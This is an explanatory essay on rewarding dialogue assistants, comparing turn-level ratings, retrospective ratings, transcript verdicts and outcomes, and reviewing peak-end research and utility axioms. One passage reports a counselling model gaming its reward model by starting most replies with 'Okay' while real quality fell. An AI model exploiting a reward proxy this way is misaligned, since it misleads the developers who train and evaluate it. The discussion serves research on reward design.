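# Turn-level versus whole-conversation judgments in rewarding dialogue assistants

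## What are the ways to judge and reward a conversation?

A dialogue assistant is a language model that answers a user's messages in a text conversation. To train it, developers have people, or other models used in their place, mark which earlier answers were good, and training makes similar answers more likely. A judgment can cover one reply or the whole conversation, and the two kinds of judgment can differ.

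A turn is a user message and the assistant's reply to it. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) writes this as $t_j = \{u_j, m_j\}$, where $u_j$ is the user's message and $m_j$ is the model's reply. A conversation is a sequence of turns. The history at any point is all the earlier turns plus the user message awaiting a reply.

Suppose a woman with a salaried job also sells pottery, and asks an assistant for help with her annual tax form.

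- **Turn 1.** She writes that she sold some pots last year and has no idea where that goes. The assistant asks how much she sold and whether she kept receipts.
- **Turn 2.** She gives the figures, and the assistant tells her which boxes to fill in.
- **Turn 3.** She asks about the kiln she bought. The assistant tells her, confidently, to deduct the whole price this year. The rules where she lives spread such a cost over several years.
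- **Turn 4.** Her totals do not match. The assistant replies with a long explanation of rounding, which is no help.
- **Turn 5.** She complains, the assistant finds two swapped digits, the totals agree, and she says thank you and files the form.

Seven months later the tax office writes to her about the kiln and encloses a bill.

Each reply in this exchange affected what she typed next. If the assistant had guessed her sales in turn 1 instead of asking, the later turns would have gone differently. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, separates live interaction of this kind from tests on fixed transcripts, where the model answers a given history and its answer doesn't affect what comes next. Most training on human preferences resembles the tests on fixed transcripts.

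### From comparisons to a reward model

Nobody can write a formula for a good reply to, say, a worried taxpayer, so developers usually rely on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect human judgments, fit a model to predict them, and train the assistant to give replies that the model rates highly.

An early and influential version came from the AI company Anthropic, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers chatted with a model about any text-based task they liked. At each turn, the model offered two replies. The worker picked the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation produced about four such choices. Workers could also indicate how strongly they preferred a reply, but the team used this only to drop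 the weakest preferences.

Each choice gives a history $x$, a preferred reply and a rejected one. The reward model is a language model adapted to output a single number, $r(x, y)$, for a reply $y$ to the history $x$. The link between these numbers and human choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers reply $a$ to reply $b$:

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

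The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Two replies with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. If $a$ scores one point higher, it has about a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises that to about 88%. Fitting adjusts the model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible, which pushes the score of each preferred reply above that of the rejected one.

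This formula depends only on differences between scores. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. The constant can also differ from one history to another. If every possible reply in turn 2 of the tax conversation gets ten extra points and those in turn 4 get none, the model predicts the same choices as before. Comparisons within a history therefore don't determine how a score from one turn compares with a score from another, which is a problem for anyone who wants to add them.

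Comparing single replies to a fixed history is useful partly because both replies answer the same message after the same exchange, so any difference between them comes from the replies themselves. It is also quick, since nobody has to wait for the user's next message, and one conversation provides several training examples. Extending the comparison over later turns takes far more conversations, because the user answers different replies with different messages, and the conversations then no longer share a history. *MICA* (2026), a paper on emotional-support dialogue, notes that the number of conversations needed to keep comparing replies to the same history grows exponentially with conversation length. For example, four candidate replies at each of five turns produce 1,024 conversations.

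The recipe has become less common since 2022 but is still used. According to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026), rewards that a program can verify, such as checks of mathematical answers or tests of computer code, are now the standard. Preference models remain useful for open-ended tasks like counselling and creative writing, and developers still typically train assistants on one reply at a time. The speech model in *Step-Audio-R1.5 Technical Report* (2026) uses a variant of the same idea, in which a reward model compares the new reply with a reference reply given the same dialogue history.

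### Raising the score

The developer takes a conversation history from a dataset, has the assistant write a reply, and scores the reply with the reward model. In the standard setup Lambert describes, one history and one reply make up a complete episode, and the reply does not affect which history comes next.

In Baldo and colleagues' method, for example, the assistant writes sixteen replies to the same history, and the reward model scores each one. Training subtracts the group's average from each score, then raises the probability of the replies that scored above average and lowers that of the rest. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because a reward model only approximates human judgment and hard optimization exploits its errors.

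The weak spots can be trivial. In the same paper's counselling experiment, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. The reward model's score kept rising, while the score on an outside test of counselling conversations fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37 by the end of training. Starting a reply with "Okay" is a problem only when it becomes a habit, which is hard to notice for a judge who sees one reply at a time.

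Reinforcement learning in general deals with longer episodes than this. Its objective is the return, the sum of the rewards received over an episode:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T.$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at turn $t$, $T$ is the number of turns, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. In standard RLHF $T$ equals 1, so the return is a single score. The assumption that rewards add up across turns enters later, when people hold five-turn conversations with an assistant trained as if every reply were the last.

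The formula doesn't specify where the rewards in a real conversation come from. *UserRL* (2025) gives every turn a reward because some turns explore, some complete a subgoal, and later ones may finish the task. In the outcome-driven setting of *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025), the reward is zero at every turn until there is a result, such as a resolved complaint or a purchase. Both approaches produce a return, but the returns can mean very different things.

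### Four schemes, one tax form

The judgments that feed these rewards come in four main forms.

| Scheme | Who judges | When | What the judge can see | Signals per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-level rating | The user, a hired rater or a model | After each reply, or later | Usually the history and the reply | Up to one per turn |
| Retrospective rating | The user who took part | At the end | The whole exchange as the user remembers it, plus private aims and feelings | One |
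| Transcript verdict | A person or model that only read the conversation | Any time after the end | The full text | One, or one for each pair of conversations |
| Outcome measure | A test, a record or an institution | Once the result exists | The result, often without the text | One, sometimes none |

Turn-level ratings are the most plentiful. If the potter taps thumbs-up or thumbs-down under each of five replies, the developer gets five ratings at almost no cost. Lambert lists these ratings among the most common ways to collect feedback on models in public use. Hiring raters to compare pairs of replies costs much more. A smaller contract runs to roughly $500,000, with the data delivered over about six weeks.

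Her marks for the five turns might be down, up, up, down, up. She gives turn 1 a thumbs-down because she wanted an answer and got a question. She gives turn 3, the bad advice about the kiln, a thumbs-up because she has no way of knowing it is bad, and a hired rater might not know either. Bai and colleagues did not expect their crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and report that the workers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons, so each of the five marks is noisy.

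For a retrospective rating, the potter answers one question as she closes the window, perhaps giving four stars out of five. Asking costs little when the users are already there, but with paid participants the developer pays for an entire conversation to get one number. The potter knows things that no outside reader does, including what she originally wanted and how close she came to giving up in turn 4, but she still does not know about the kiln. The screen that Anthropic's crowdworkers used in 2022 also had room for an overall rating, as Lambert notes, but Anthropic trained the reward model on the choices between replies.

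The verdict on a transcript depends heavily on who reads it. An accountant would probably fail this conversation on turn 3 alone, but accountants are expensive. A lay reader would see some confusion in turn 4 and a conversation that ended well. A language model can read thousands of transcripts cheaply, but whether it catches the problem with the kiln depends on what it has learned about tax. Written criteria can narrow the differences between readers. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) generated lessons between a teacher and a student and had them judged in pairs against a written statement of what effective learning is. Each comparison of two complete conversations yields only one bit of information, which is which conversation was better.

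The outcome measure for the tax form is whether the tax office accepted it without correction. The office did not, so the conversation is recorded as a failure, seven months after it took place. This is the only scheme certain to take the kiln into account. It is also the slowest, and it requires access to the potter's dealings with the tax office, which few developers will have or should want. Other outcomes are easier to obtain. Lang and colleagues also trained a simulated car dealer on the price at which it sold the car, and Wu and colleagues extract the finished answer or document from a conversation and compare it with a reference. An outcome does not show which turn was responsible for it. Finding that turn is the problem of credit assignment, and training on whole-conversation verdicts requires some way to solve it.

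Developers can also combine schemes. The conversation reward in *CollabLLM* adds a measure of task success to a model's rating of how engaging the exchange was, then subtracts a capped penalty for length. Computing this reward during training required many complete conversations, and collecting several continuations from real people for each candidate reply would have cost too much. The team instead used a user simulator, a language model prompted to play the user. A simulator has no real task to finish and loses no time to a bad conversation. If it rates the conversation at the end, then however the dataset labels that rating, it is closer to a transcript judgment than to a retrospective one.

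### Do good turns add up?

Training on turn-level ratings relies on the usually unstated assumption that a conversation made of good turns is a good conversation. The assumption is visible in the work of Baldo and colleagues, who let their counselling model continue its own conversations with a simulated patient for up to four replies, scored every reply, and used the mean as the reward for the whole. Wu and colleagues reject the assumption as a general principle, writing that a higher sum of single-turn rewards may not imply a higher final reward. Their example is an assistant that drafts a fine introduction and a fine list of conclusions for an article that is not coherent as a whole. The argument is persuasive, but experiments are needed to show how often this happens and how much it matters.

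The assumption can fail because people judge a past episode largely by its most intense moment and its last, a finding from research on remembered experience called the peak-end rule. If that carries over to assistants, the potter's four-star rating depends more on the swapped digits than on the boxes in turn 2, and a plain average of her thumbs ratings won't reproduce it. Ratings given during the conversation also have problems. Lambert observes that preferences shift while people label many examples in a row, although the usual models treat those labels as independent.

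Judging each turn separately can also fail because turns depend on one another. The question in turn 1 earned a thumbs-down, but it made turn 2 possible. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that ordinary preference data teach assistants to guess, since a rater who sees only the next reply tends to prefer a complete answer that presumes too much over a question that leaves the request unanswered. They propose judging after one further exchange, when the rater can see what the question led to. Lang and colleagues make the same point with a seller whose opening price looks far too high until the sale goes through.

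The remaining source of failure is what the judgments measure. The thumbs record whether the potter liked each reply, while the tax office's letter records whether the form was right. However a developer chose the weights for the five thumbs, even by learning them from data, the reply about the kiln would still count in the assistant's favour, because the potter gave turn 3 a thumbs-up.

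## What did the peak-end and duration-neglect experiments find?

The potter in the tax example rated each reply while she was still working on the form, and gave the conversation four stars after she had finished. Psychologists have compared these two kinds of judgment since the early 1990s, mostly using pain and short films. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, call them instant utility and remembered utility. Instant utility is how good or bad a moment feels, as the person reports it at the time. Remembered utility is the person's later judgment of how pleasant or unpleasant the whole episode was. The potter's thumb ratings are closer to the first and her star rating to the second, though the match is loose, because she used the thumbs to rate the replies rather than how she felt.

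How do moments turn into a verdict on the whole? One guess is that people add them up. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, illustrate this with painful injections. If nine injections are worse than seven by exactly the pain of the eighth and ninth, then total suffering is a sum. Their own guess was that memory keeps a few snapshots and that people average those. The peak-end rule is the version with two snapshots. For momentary ratings $u_1, \dots, u_T$,

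$$\text{sum} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t, \qquad \text{peak-end} = \frac{u_{\text{peak}} + u_T}{2},$$

where $u_{\text{peak}}$ is the most intense rating. (Researchers often take the end to be the last few seconds or minutes.) A longer episode has more terms in the sum but still only two snapshots. The rule therefore implies duration neglect, meaning that length has little or no effect on the later verdict beyond its effect on the feelings themselves.

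The two guesses differ most clearly for a painful episode with a milder stretch of pain added at the end. The extra pain must make the episode seem worse if people add up the pain, but it can make the episode seem better if they average the peak and the end.

### Lists of numbers and film clips

In an early test by Varey and Kahneman, which Fredrickson and Kahneman summarize, people judged a stranger's discomfort using only a list of ratings taken every five minutes. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 as less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although it adds five minutes of discomfort. The peak and end ratings together accounted for 94% of the variation in their judgments, and duration added only 3%.

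The sum of the ratings rises from 15 to 19 when the last number is added, so these people were not adding up the ratings. The peak-end average falls from 8 to 6, as the peak-end rule predicts, but the plain average also falls, from 5 to 4.75. Because a milder ending can lower both averages, the result doesn't show which one people used. Several of the more famous experiments have the same problem.

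Fredrickson and Kahneman then studied people's own experiences. Thirty-two participants at Berkeley watched sixteen short, plotless clips, such as penguins diving off a glacier or a medical film of an amputation. Twelve of the clips came in two lengths, one about three times as long as the other, and each participant saw only one version of each. While watching, participants moved a slider to show how good or bad they felt, and a computer recorded the slider's position every second. After each clip, they marked a line to show how much pleasure or discomfort they had felt overall.

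Peak and end together had a correlation of .78 with the overall rating for the pleasant clips and .69 for the unpleasant ones. A correlation of 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 is none. With peak and end held constant, the correlation between duration and the overall rating was .06 for pleasant clips and −.02 for unpleasant ones. Longer unpleasant clips did get somewhat worse ratings, but this is explained by the slider readings, which worsened as those clips went on. For a pleasant clip of waves breaking on a beach, the average slider reading stayed positive throughout, so the long version gave more total pleasure, yet it scored 45 out of 100 and the short version 51.

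The evidence for the peak-end rule is less clear. For unpleasant clips, the peak alone predicted the overall rating slightly better (.76) than the peak and end combined, and the end added nothing detectable once the peak was known. Fredrickson and Kahneman also calculated the mean slider reading for each clip but dropped it because it added no information. They had deliberately chosen clips that stayed much the same throughout, so the peak, end and mean were nearly equal (peak and end correlated .91 for the unpleasant clips), and their effects could hardly be separated.

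A second study asked 96 other participants to rank the clips for use in a future videotape. Some knew about the ranking before they watched, and others learned of it only afterwards and ranked from memory. For unpleasant clips, duration correlated .24 with the rankings of the first group and .12 with those of the second. The difference was only marginally significant, but there was no sign that people took more account of length when they judged later.

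### Choosing the longer pain

People might not act on the ratings they mark on a line, so Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, asked people to choose which of two pains to repeat.

Thirty-two male students each went through two trials. In the short one, they held a hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In the long one, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the experimenter warmed the water by about one degree. Most students found the last 30 seconds still unpleasant but distinctly less painful. When asked which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the long one, even though it involved more total pain.

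The subgroup results are better evidence than the total. Among the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points on a 0–14 scale during the last half minute, 17 chose the long trial. Of the other eleven, who felt little or no relief, six chose the short trial and five chose the long one. In a replication without the discomfort meter, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial, so rating each moment had not created the effect.

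Forgetting explains only part of this. Six students thought the long trial had been the shorter one, nine noticed no difference, and 17 correctly identified the longer trial. Their beliefs about the durations had little to do with their choices. Just after comparing the two durations, one student muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense."

Schreiber and Kahneman got the same kind of result with noise. After hearing an unpleasant ten-second sound both alone and with four quieter seconds added, people preferred to repeat the longer version.

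These preferences depend on judging the two episodes separately. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin describe unpublished experiments in which people who had to choose between a long and a short profile of discomfort almost always chose the short one. When people rated such profiles one at a time, most followed the peak-end rule. A user who gives a star rating at the end of a chat is also judging a single episode, with no second conversation to compare it to.

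### Colonoscopies, and the people watching them

Redelmeier and Kahneman studied patients at a Toronto hospital who were undergoing a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. The patients reported their pain every 60 seconds and later rated the procedure as a whole. Procedures lasted 23 minutes on average, but their length varied widely. The overall rating had a correlation of .67 with the peak-end average and .03 with duration. Patients undergoing lithotripsy, which breaks up kidney stones, showed a similar pattern.

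For 53 of the colonoscopy patients, an observer in the room estimated the pain each minute so that the patient did not have to report it. The peak-end average of the observer's estimates predicted the patients' own later ratings with a correlation of .71. The physicians' overall ratings also tracked the worst and final moments but not duration. Their answers about whether the patient should have had more anaesthetic had a correlation of only .05 with the length of the procedure.

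Physicians do not feel their patients' pain, so how people remember their own pain cannot fully explain the effect. At least part of it seems to come from how people evaluate a sequence, whether or not they lived through it. However, the physicians were present throughout, unlike someone who reads a transcript. Varey and Kahneman's participants, who saw only a column of numbers, are closer to that reader, although a column of numbers is still very different from a conversation.

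*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) tested whether a gentler ending causes a better memory, which these correlations don't show. In this randomized trial of 682 patients, the doctor let the tip of the instrument rest in place for up to three minutes after the examination for half of them before removing it. This is uncomfortable but usually hurts less than the examination itself. The patients did not know which version they had received.

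| | Usual procedure | Prolonged ending |
|---|---|---|
| Pain in the last three minutes (0–10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Average pain throughout (0–10) | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Overall discomfort, judged afterwards (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The improvement in the overall rating is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is modest, at half a point out of ten. The difference in return rates, over a median of about five years, could easily be due to chance. It became statistically significant only when Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for earlier colonoscopies, the reason for the procedure and what the doctors found. After this adjustment, the odds of returning were 41% higher, with a confidence interval from 2% to 96%. Retellings tend to leave out the adjustment. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* (Armitage, 2025), for example, reports only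 that return rates were significantly higher.

One result from the trial fits the peak-end rule poorly. The plain average of a patient's pain reports was the best predictor of their overall rating, with a correlation of .56, compared with .44 for the peak, .33 for the last three minutes and .10 for duration. An equally weighted combination of peak and end would have reached only about .54 if the two were uncorrelated, and less if they were positively correlated. The trial supports the claim that endings matter and that duration barely does, but it gives no reason to think that patients ignored the rest of the experience.

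### Peak-end or just the average?

*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022), the largest summary of this research, combined 174 effect sizes. The peak-end score had a correlation of .581 with retrospective ratings (95% confidence interval .487 to .661), so it accounted for about a third of the variation in ratings. It predicted ratings better than the first moment, the least intense moment, the trend or the variability did, but only about as well as the plain average of all the moments. Duration had essentially no effect, and the peak seems to matter more than the end.

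The two scores are usually correlated, because a bad episode tends to have a bad average, a bad worst moment and a bad ending. The rules can therefore tie even if people don't use both, and the choice between them can still matter. In the four invented conversations below, a user rates each turn from 0 to 5.

| Conversation | Rating of each turn | Sum | Mean | Peak-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 4, 4, 3 | 17 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
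| B | 1, 1, 2, 1, 1 | 6 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| C | 1, 1, 5, 1, 4 | 12 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| D | 2, ten times over | 20 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Every rule puts A above B. A researcher who collects mostly conversations like these two will find that the mean and the peak-end score both predict the final rating well, but won't learn which one users rely on. C is the informative case because it comes first by peak-end but second, well behind A, by the mean. D comes first by the sum and third by both other rules. The duration-neglect experiments are strong evidence against D coming first. Only studies in which peaks and endings differ from averages can settle whether A or C does.

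Hsu, Propp and colleagues (2018), in *Mental effort and discomfort*, designed their experiment to partly separate the peak from the end. They had 401 people add pairs of numbers under time pressure for five to nine one-minute blocks. The first and last blocks were of medium difficulty and the hardest came between them, so the worst moment was rarely the last. Participants rated their discomfort after every block and gave an overall rating a few minutes after the task. The overall rating correlated .84 with the peak, .76 with the end, .86 with the average and −.03 with duration.

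Hsu and colleagues then checked whether either rule made the other unnecessary. Peak and end explained 73% of the variation in the overall rating, and adding the average explained another 3.8%. When they started from the average, adding peak and end explained another 2.4%. So each rule added a little information that the other lacked. The study's large sample and live ratings make this near-tie hard to dismiss.

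Two smaller studies reached opposite conclusions. In *From Experience to Memory*, Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues (2019) showed 40 students a virtual-reality film of about fourteen minutes. The viewer is an android brought to life by two delighted scientists, one of whom then kills the other and unplugs the viewer. Right after the film, the most positive moment best predicted how good or bad the students said the experience had been, explaining 42% of the variation, against 29% for the average. The peak-end score was not a significant predictor. About a week later, the average was the best predictor, explaining 46%, against 29% for the peak-end score.

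Xie and Li (2026), in *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks*, found the opposite with a commercial app for learning English words. Among 32 students, the overall rating of how the session felt correlated at .76 with the peak-end score but only .31 with the average over all the app's pages. Students who learned eight words gave about the same overall ratings as students who learned four. However, with only sixteen people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, and the longer session involved more work.

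Both studies were small, and both collected their "momentary" ratings afterward, when memory had already shaped them. Strijbosch and colleagues had students retell the film and then rate each part of their retelling, while Xie and Li had students rate each page as they watched a replay. The disagreement between the results probably reflects the difference between a horror plot and a vocabulary drill as much as any general rule, and neither study settles whether the peak-end rule holds.

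Xie and Li's second experiment is more persuasive, because they changed the moments themselves. They added a warmer colour scheme and cartoon figures to the app's completion page, its final check-in page, both or neither, and had 56 new students learn the same eight words. Improving either page alone raised the rating of the whole session, but improving the second page helped less when the first already looked better. Students who saw both improvements also recalled more words than those who saw neither, so the changes were not entirely cosmetic.

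### Longer episodes, later judgments, different questions

The peak-end rule does worse over longer stretches of life. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reviews the conditions that affect it. Miron-Shatz had people in three national samples reconstruct a day and then judge it as a whole. The best predictor of their judgment was an average of the day's parts, weighted by length. People largely ignored how the day had ended, and peaks mattered mainly when they compared one day with another. For holidays of two to sixteen days, the average over the days was again the best predictor of how happy people remembered being.

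The delay before people give a rating also matters. In another study of holidays, which Strijbosch and colleagues discuss, peaks and endings predicted people's ratings the next day and three weeks later, but not after seven weeks. By then people may be relying more on what they know about such holidays in general than on particular moments. Duration can also regain its influence when something draws attention to it, as probably happens when people wait for a doctor.

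Li, Yi and colleagues themselves studied medical consultations, in which an expert gives advice in conversation, so the setting is closer to a chat than the cold-water experiments are. They surveyed 324 patients, typically about four minutes after the visit. Trust in the physician correlated .86 with the patient's rating of the end of the visit, .84 with the rating of the process and .83 with the rating of the high point, so the correlation was only slightly stronger for the ending. Patients gave all these ratings on one occasion, so anyone in a generous mood would have marked everything high. The researchers had also chosen in advance which moments counted as high points, while in the pain studies the peak was whatever each patient reported as worst.

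Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, analysed more than 130,000 reports of momentary well-being in everyday life from 1,889 people in four samples. When participants later judged the whole period, they gave extra weight to its peaks and its end. The size of the effect depended on whether the question asked for a global judgment or something more specific, and on whether the peak was defined as a single moment, a day or a week. Users may therefore draw on different parts of the same conversation when a rating screen asks "How was your conversation?" rather than "How useful were the replies?"

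### How close is a chat to these experiments?

None of these people were talking to a language model, so whether the results apply to a chat depends on how similar the situations are. Some of the conditions match well. Many conversations with an assistant last minutes, as the colonoscopies and the adding task did. If the rating request appears when the conversation ends, the user judges that conversation almost immediately and on its own. Researchers have often found peak-end effects and duration neglect under these conditions.

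Conversations with dialogue assistants usually don't involve strong feeling. An hour of help with a spreadsheet may have no real peak, and evidence from ordinary, low-intensity episodes tends to favor the average over the peak and end as a predictor of overall judgments. Conversations about grief or a frightening diagnosis are different, so a single rule for weighting turns could fit one kind of conversation and not another.

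As Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin point out, none of the episodes they reviewed from the classic experiments combined pleasant and unpleasant moments. A chat often does, and then it is unclear which moment is the peak. Suppose the potter's feelings over her five turns, on a scale from −5 to +5, were −1, 2, 2, −4 and 3. If the peak is her most intense moment, the −4 in turn 4, averaging it with the final 3 gives a peak-end score of −0.5. If the peak is her best moment, the score is 3. The plain average of all five turns is 0.4. Anyone applying the peak-end rule to this chat therefore has to decide first how to define the peak, and that choice determines whether the score is negative or positive.

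People in the pain and film studies were also passive, whereas the potter asks the questions and has a form to finish. Hsu and colleagues' participants were more active, since they had sums to do. Their willingness to do another round depended partly on how uncomfortable the last block had been, but more on how well they thought they had done. The number of sums they got right made no detectable difference. If users of an assistant behave the same way, a rating at the end will partly reflect whether they believe the task went well, as well as how they remember feeling.

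One older experiment did use real conversations, though between two people. Fredrickson had new acquaintances talk for three half-hour sessions and report how they had felt during each, with the help of video recordings. Feelings during the last session closely matched the overall view of the relationship among people who believed they were finished, but not among those who expected to continue on another day. The potter's last turn is an ending in this sense, because she files her form and is done. Someone who uses an assistant every day on a long project may never reach such an ending, so the latest session might carry no special weight.

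## When does adding up turn ratings give the value of the whole?

The pain and film experiments showed that people don't judge an episode by adding up its moments. Calling the students' choice of the longer cold-water trial an error requires a standard for how episodes should be judged. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman and colleagues proposed such a standard and proved which assumptions lead to it. A developer who scores a conversation by adding up its turn ratings relies on much the same assumptions, usually without stating them.

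### Why moments might add up

The proposed standard is total utility, which an observer calculates by fixed rules from a complete record of how good or bad each moment felt. Unlike remembered utility, it doesn't depend on the person's later judgment of the experience. The idea goes back to the economist Edgeworth, who in 1881 imagined a machine that would trace a person's pleasure as a curve. The area between the curve and the zero line would be the quantity of happiness.

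Three axioms lead to this area, or something close to it:

1. Adding a neutral stretch, one that feels neither good nor bad, leaves the total unchanged.
2. Making a moment better never lowers the total.
3. Replacing one part of an episode with a part that has a higher total improves the whole, whatever comes before or after.

The third axiom implies separability, which means that the contribution of one stretch doesn't depend on its neighbours. Given a technical continuity condition, Kahneman and colleagues prove that the three axioms hold exactly when the ranking of episodes follows

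$$U = \int_0^T v\big(u(t)\big)\,dt, \qquad v(0)=0,$$

where $u(t)$ is the feeling at time $t$ and $v$ is a function that never decreases. If all turns last equally long, this amounts to adding up $v(u_t)$ over the turns.

The proof divides an episode into equal pieces. The value is then a sum with one term per piece, by an older theorem on separable preferences, but the first piece could still follow a different formula from the last. The first axiom rules this out by requiring that a piece rated +2 be worth the same alone, followed by three neutral pieces, or preceded by them. A +2 is therefore worth the same in every position, and the same function $v$ applies to every piece.

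It follows that order doesn't matter, a property called time neutrality. The sequences +2, 0, −2 and −2, 0, +2 have the same total. A return with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 violates time neutrality because it gives later turns less weight. Kahneman and colleagues accept that a person deciding today may care less about next year, but they see no reason for total utility to favour early moments over late ones, because it isn't assessed from any particular date.

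The function $v$ is needed because ratings may only give an order. In *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, a critical review of the theory, Mitrouchev (2023) explains how an observer could calibrate them. If one minute at −5 is as bad as two minutes at −3, then −5 should count twice as much as −3. A fourth axiom assumes that differences between ratings are already meaningful, which makes $v$ unnecessary, so the ratings can simply be summed.

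The axioms rule out the mean as a measure of value. A conversation with one turn rated 3 has a higher mean than a conversation with four turns rated 2. Adding the same neutral turn, rated 0, to each changes the means to 1.5 and 1.6, which reverses the order. The axioms also rule out the peak-end average, because a neutral turn after a good ending lowers it.

As its creators state early on, the theory applies only where a separate value judgment has already established that felt experience is what counts. They call this set of cases "certainly not empty". In *Back to Kahneman*, Read (2024) proposes two conditions for this judgment. The measurement must capture everything relevant about each moment, and the episode must be independent of the rest of the person's life, so that adding it would change nothing else. The tax conversation fails the second condition when the letter about the kiln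 arrives. Idle talk about football on a long train journey comes closer to meeting both.

### Do turns satisfy the axioms?

A reply's worth depends on what came before it, which is the obvious objection to separability. "How much did you sell?" is a good question in turn 1 but an irritating one in turn 3, after the potter has given the figure. In a similar case discussed by Kahneman and colleagues, whether a strenuous walk or a book makes for a better afternoon depends on whether the person spent the morning playing tennis or working at a computer. They answer that events interact, but reports of feelings already include the interaction. Someone tired from tennis enjoys the walk less, and that lower rating goes into the sum.

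Mitrouchev finds this unconvincing. In his example, John plays football, which he rates 6, and then has a beer, which he rates 7, for a total of 13. If he has the beer first, he rates it 5, and then rates football −3 because he is running on a full stomach, for a total of 2. Mitrouchev uses this to argue that order matters, but adding up the ratings already reflects that, since the worse order gets the lower total. The example is better evidence for a narrower point, that a rating applies only to the history in which it was given. A reply that earned +2 in one conversation may deserve −1 in the next. Turns in a chat are usually seconds or minutes apart, but Mitrouchev suggests that separability is plausible only for episodes far enough apart in time that one doesn't affect the experience of the other.

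The defence of separability works for feelings because later events cannot change how a moment felt, but they can change how useful a reply was. Suppose an assistant suggests a flight on 4 June and then a hotel for the night of 3 June only, and the user likes both and rates each +2. Replacing the flight with a less comfortable one on 3 June, rated +1, lowers the sum but makes the trip possible. If the ratings are supposed to measure usefulness, this contradicts the third axiom. The same problem arises when the assistant retracts advice four turns later. The user was satisfied on first reading it, but the advice turned out to be worthless, and the old rating stays in the sum unless somebody changes it.

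Time neutrality is also doubtful because much of a chat's value lies in what it produces. If an assistant writes three versions of a cover letter, each replacing the one before, and they are rated +2, 0 and −2, the user is left with the worst version. In the reverse order she is left with the best, but the ratings sum to zero either way. The last turn deserves more weight here because she will send that version, a reason unrelated to memory.

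The philosopher Derek Parfit, whose defence of time neutrality Mitrouchev discusses, imagines a man who doesn't care about pains he will suffer on any future Tuesday. Parfit thinks this is irrational because the day on which a pain falls is no reason to care less about it. By that test, it is fine to give extra weight to the final draft, but giving extra weight to the final turn of every conversation, including those that produce nothing, would need some other justification.

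Even where only feelings count, a sum of turn ratings can differ from the integral over time, because it gives the same weight to a reply that takes five seconds to read and one that takes ten minutes to understand. If a one-minute turn gets +1 and a ten-minute turn gets −1, the ratings add up to 0, but weighting them by minutes gives −9.

Turn scores can always be defined so that they add up to the final score of the conversation. Let $S_t$ be the score of the conversation after $t$ turns under any rule, with $S_0 = 0$, and let each turn's score be the change it made, $S_t - S_{t-1}$. But users don't rate turns this way, and someone who rates turn 2 of the trip conversation can't know how it will affect the whole.

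Researchers in reinforcement learning have noticed this problem. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) keeps the ordinary sum for mathematical convenience but cites the peak-end rule and acknowledges that the sum may be a poor model of human judges. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) instead lets the reward at each step depend on a hidden summary of the earlier steps. One proposed use is learning from customers' star ratings of a holiday-planning agent, where the summary could represent whatever biases affected those ratings.

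### Where is zero?

There is a problem with adding up turn ratings even if they measure the right thing, the turns are equally long, and nothing later overturns a rating. Take two conversations rated on a scale from −3 to +3, where B is A plus one more turn, rated −1. The last two rows show the same conversations with 4 added to every rating.

| Conversation | Ratings | Sum | Mean | Peak-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
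| A | +1, +1, −2, −2 | −2 | −0.5 | −2 |
| B | +1, +1, −2, −2, −1 | −3 | −0.6 | −1.5 |
| A, plus 4 | 5, 5, 2, 2 | 14 | 3.5 | 2 |
| B, plus 4 | 5, 5, 2, 2, 3 | 17 | 3.4 | 2.5 |

(The peak is one of the turns rated −2 throughout, which become 2s in the lower rows.)

On the original scale, A scores higher on the sum and the mean, but B scores higher on the peak-end average. As in the cold-water result, a milder bad moment at the end improves the peak-end score. Under the axioms, A ranks higher for any choice of $v$, because a turn below zero can never raise the total.

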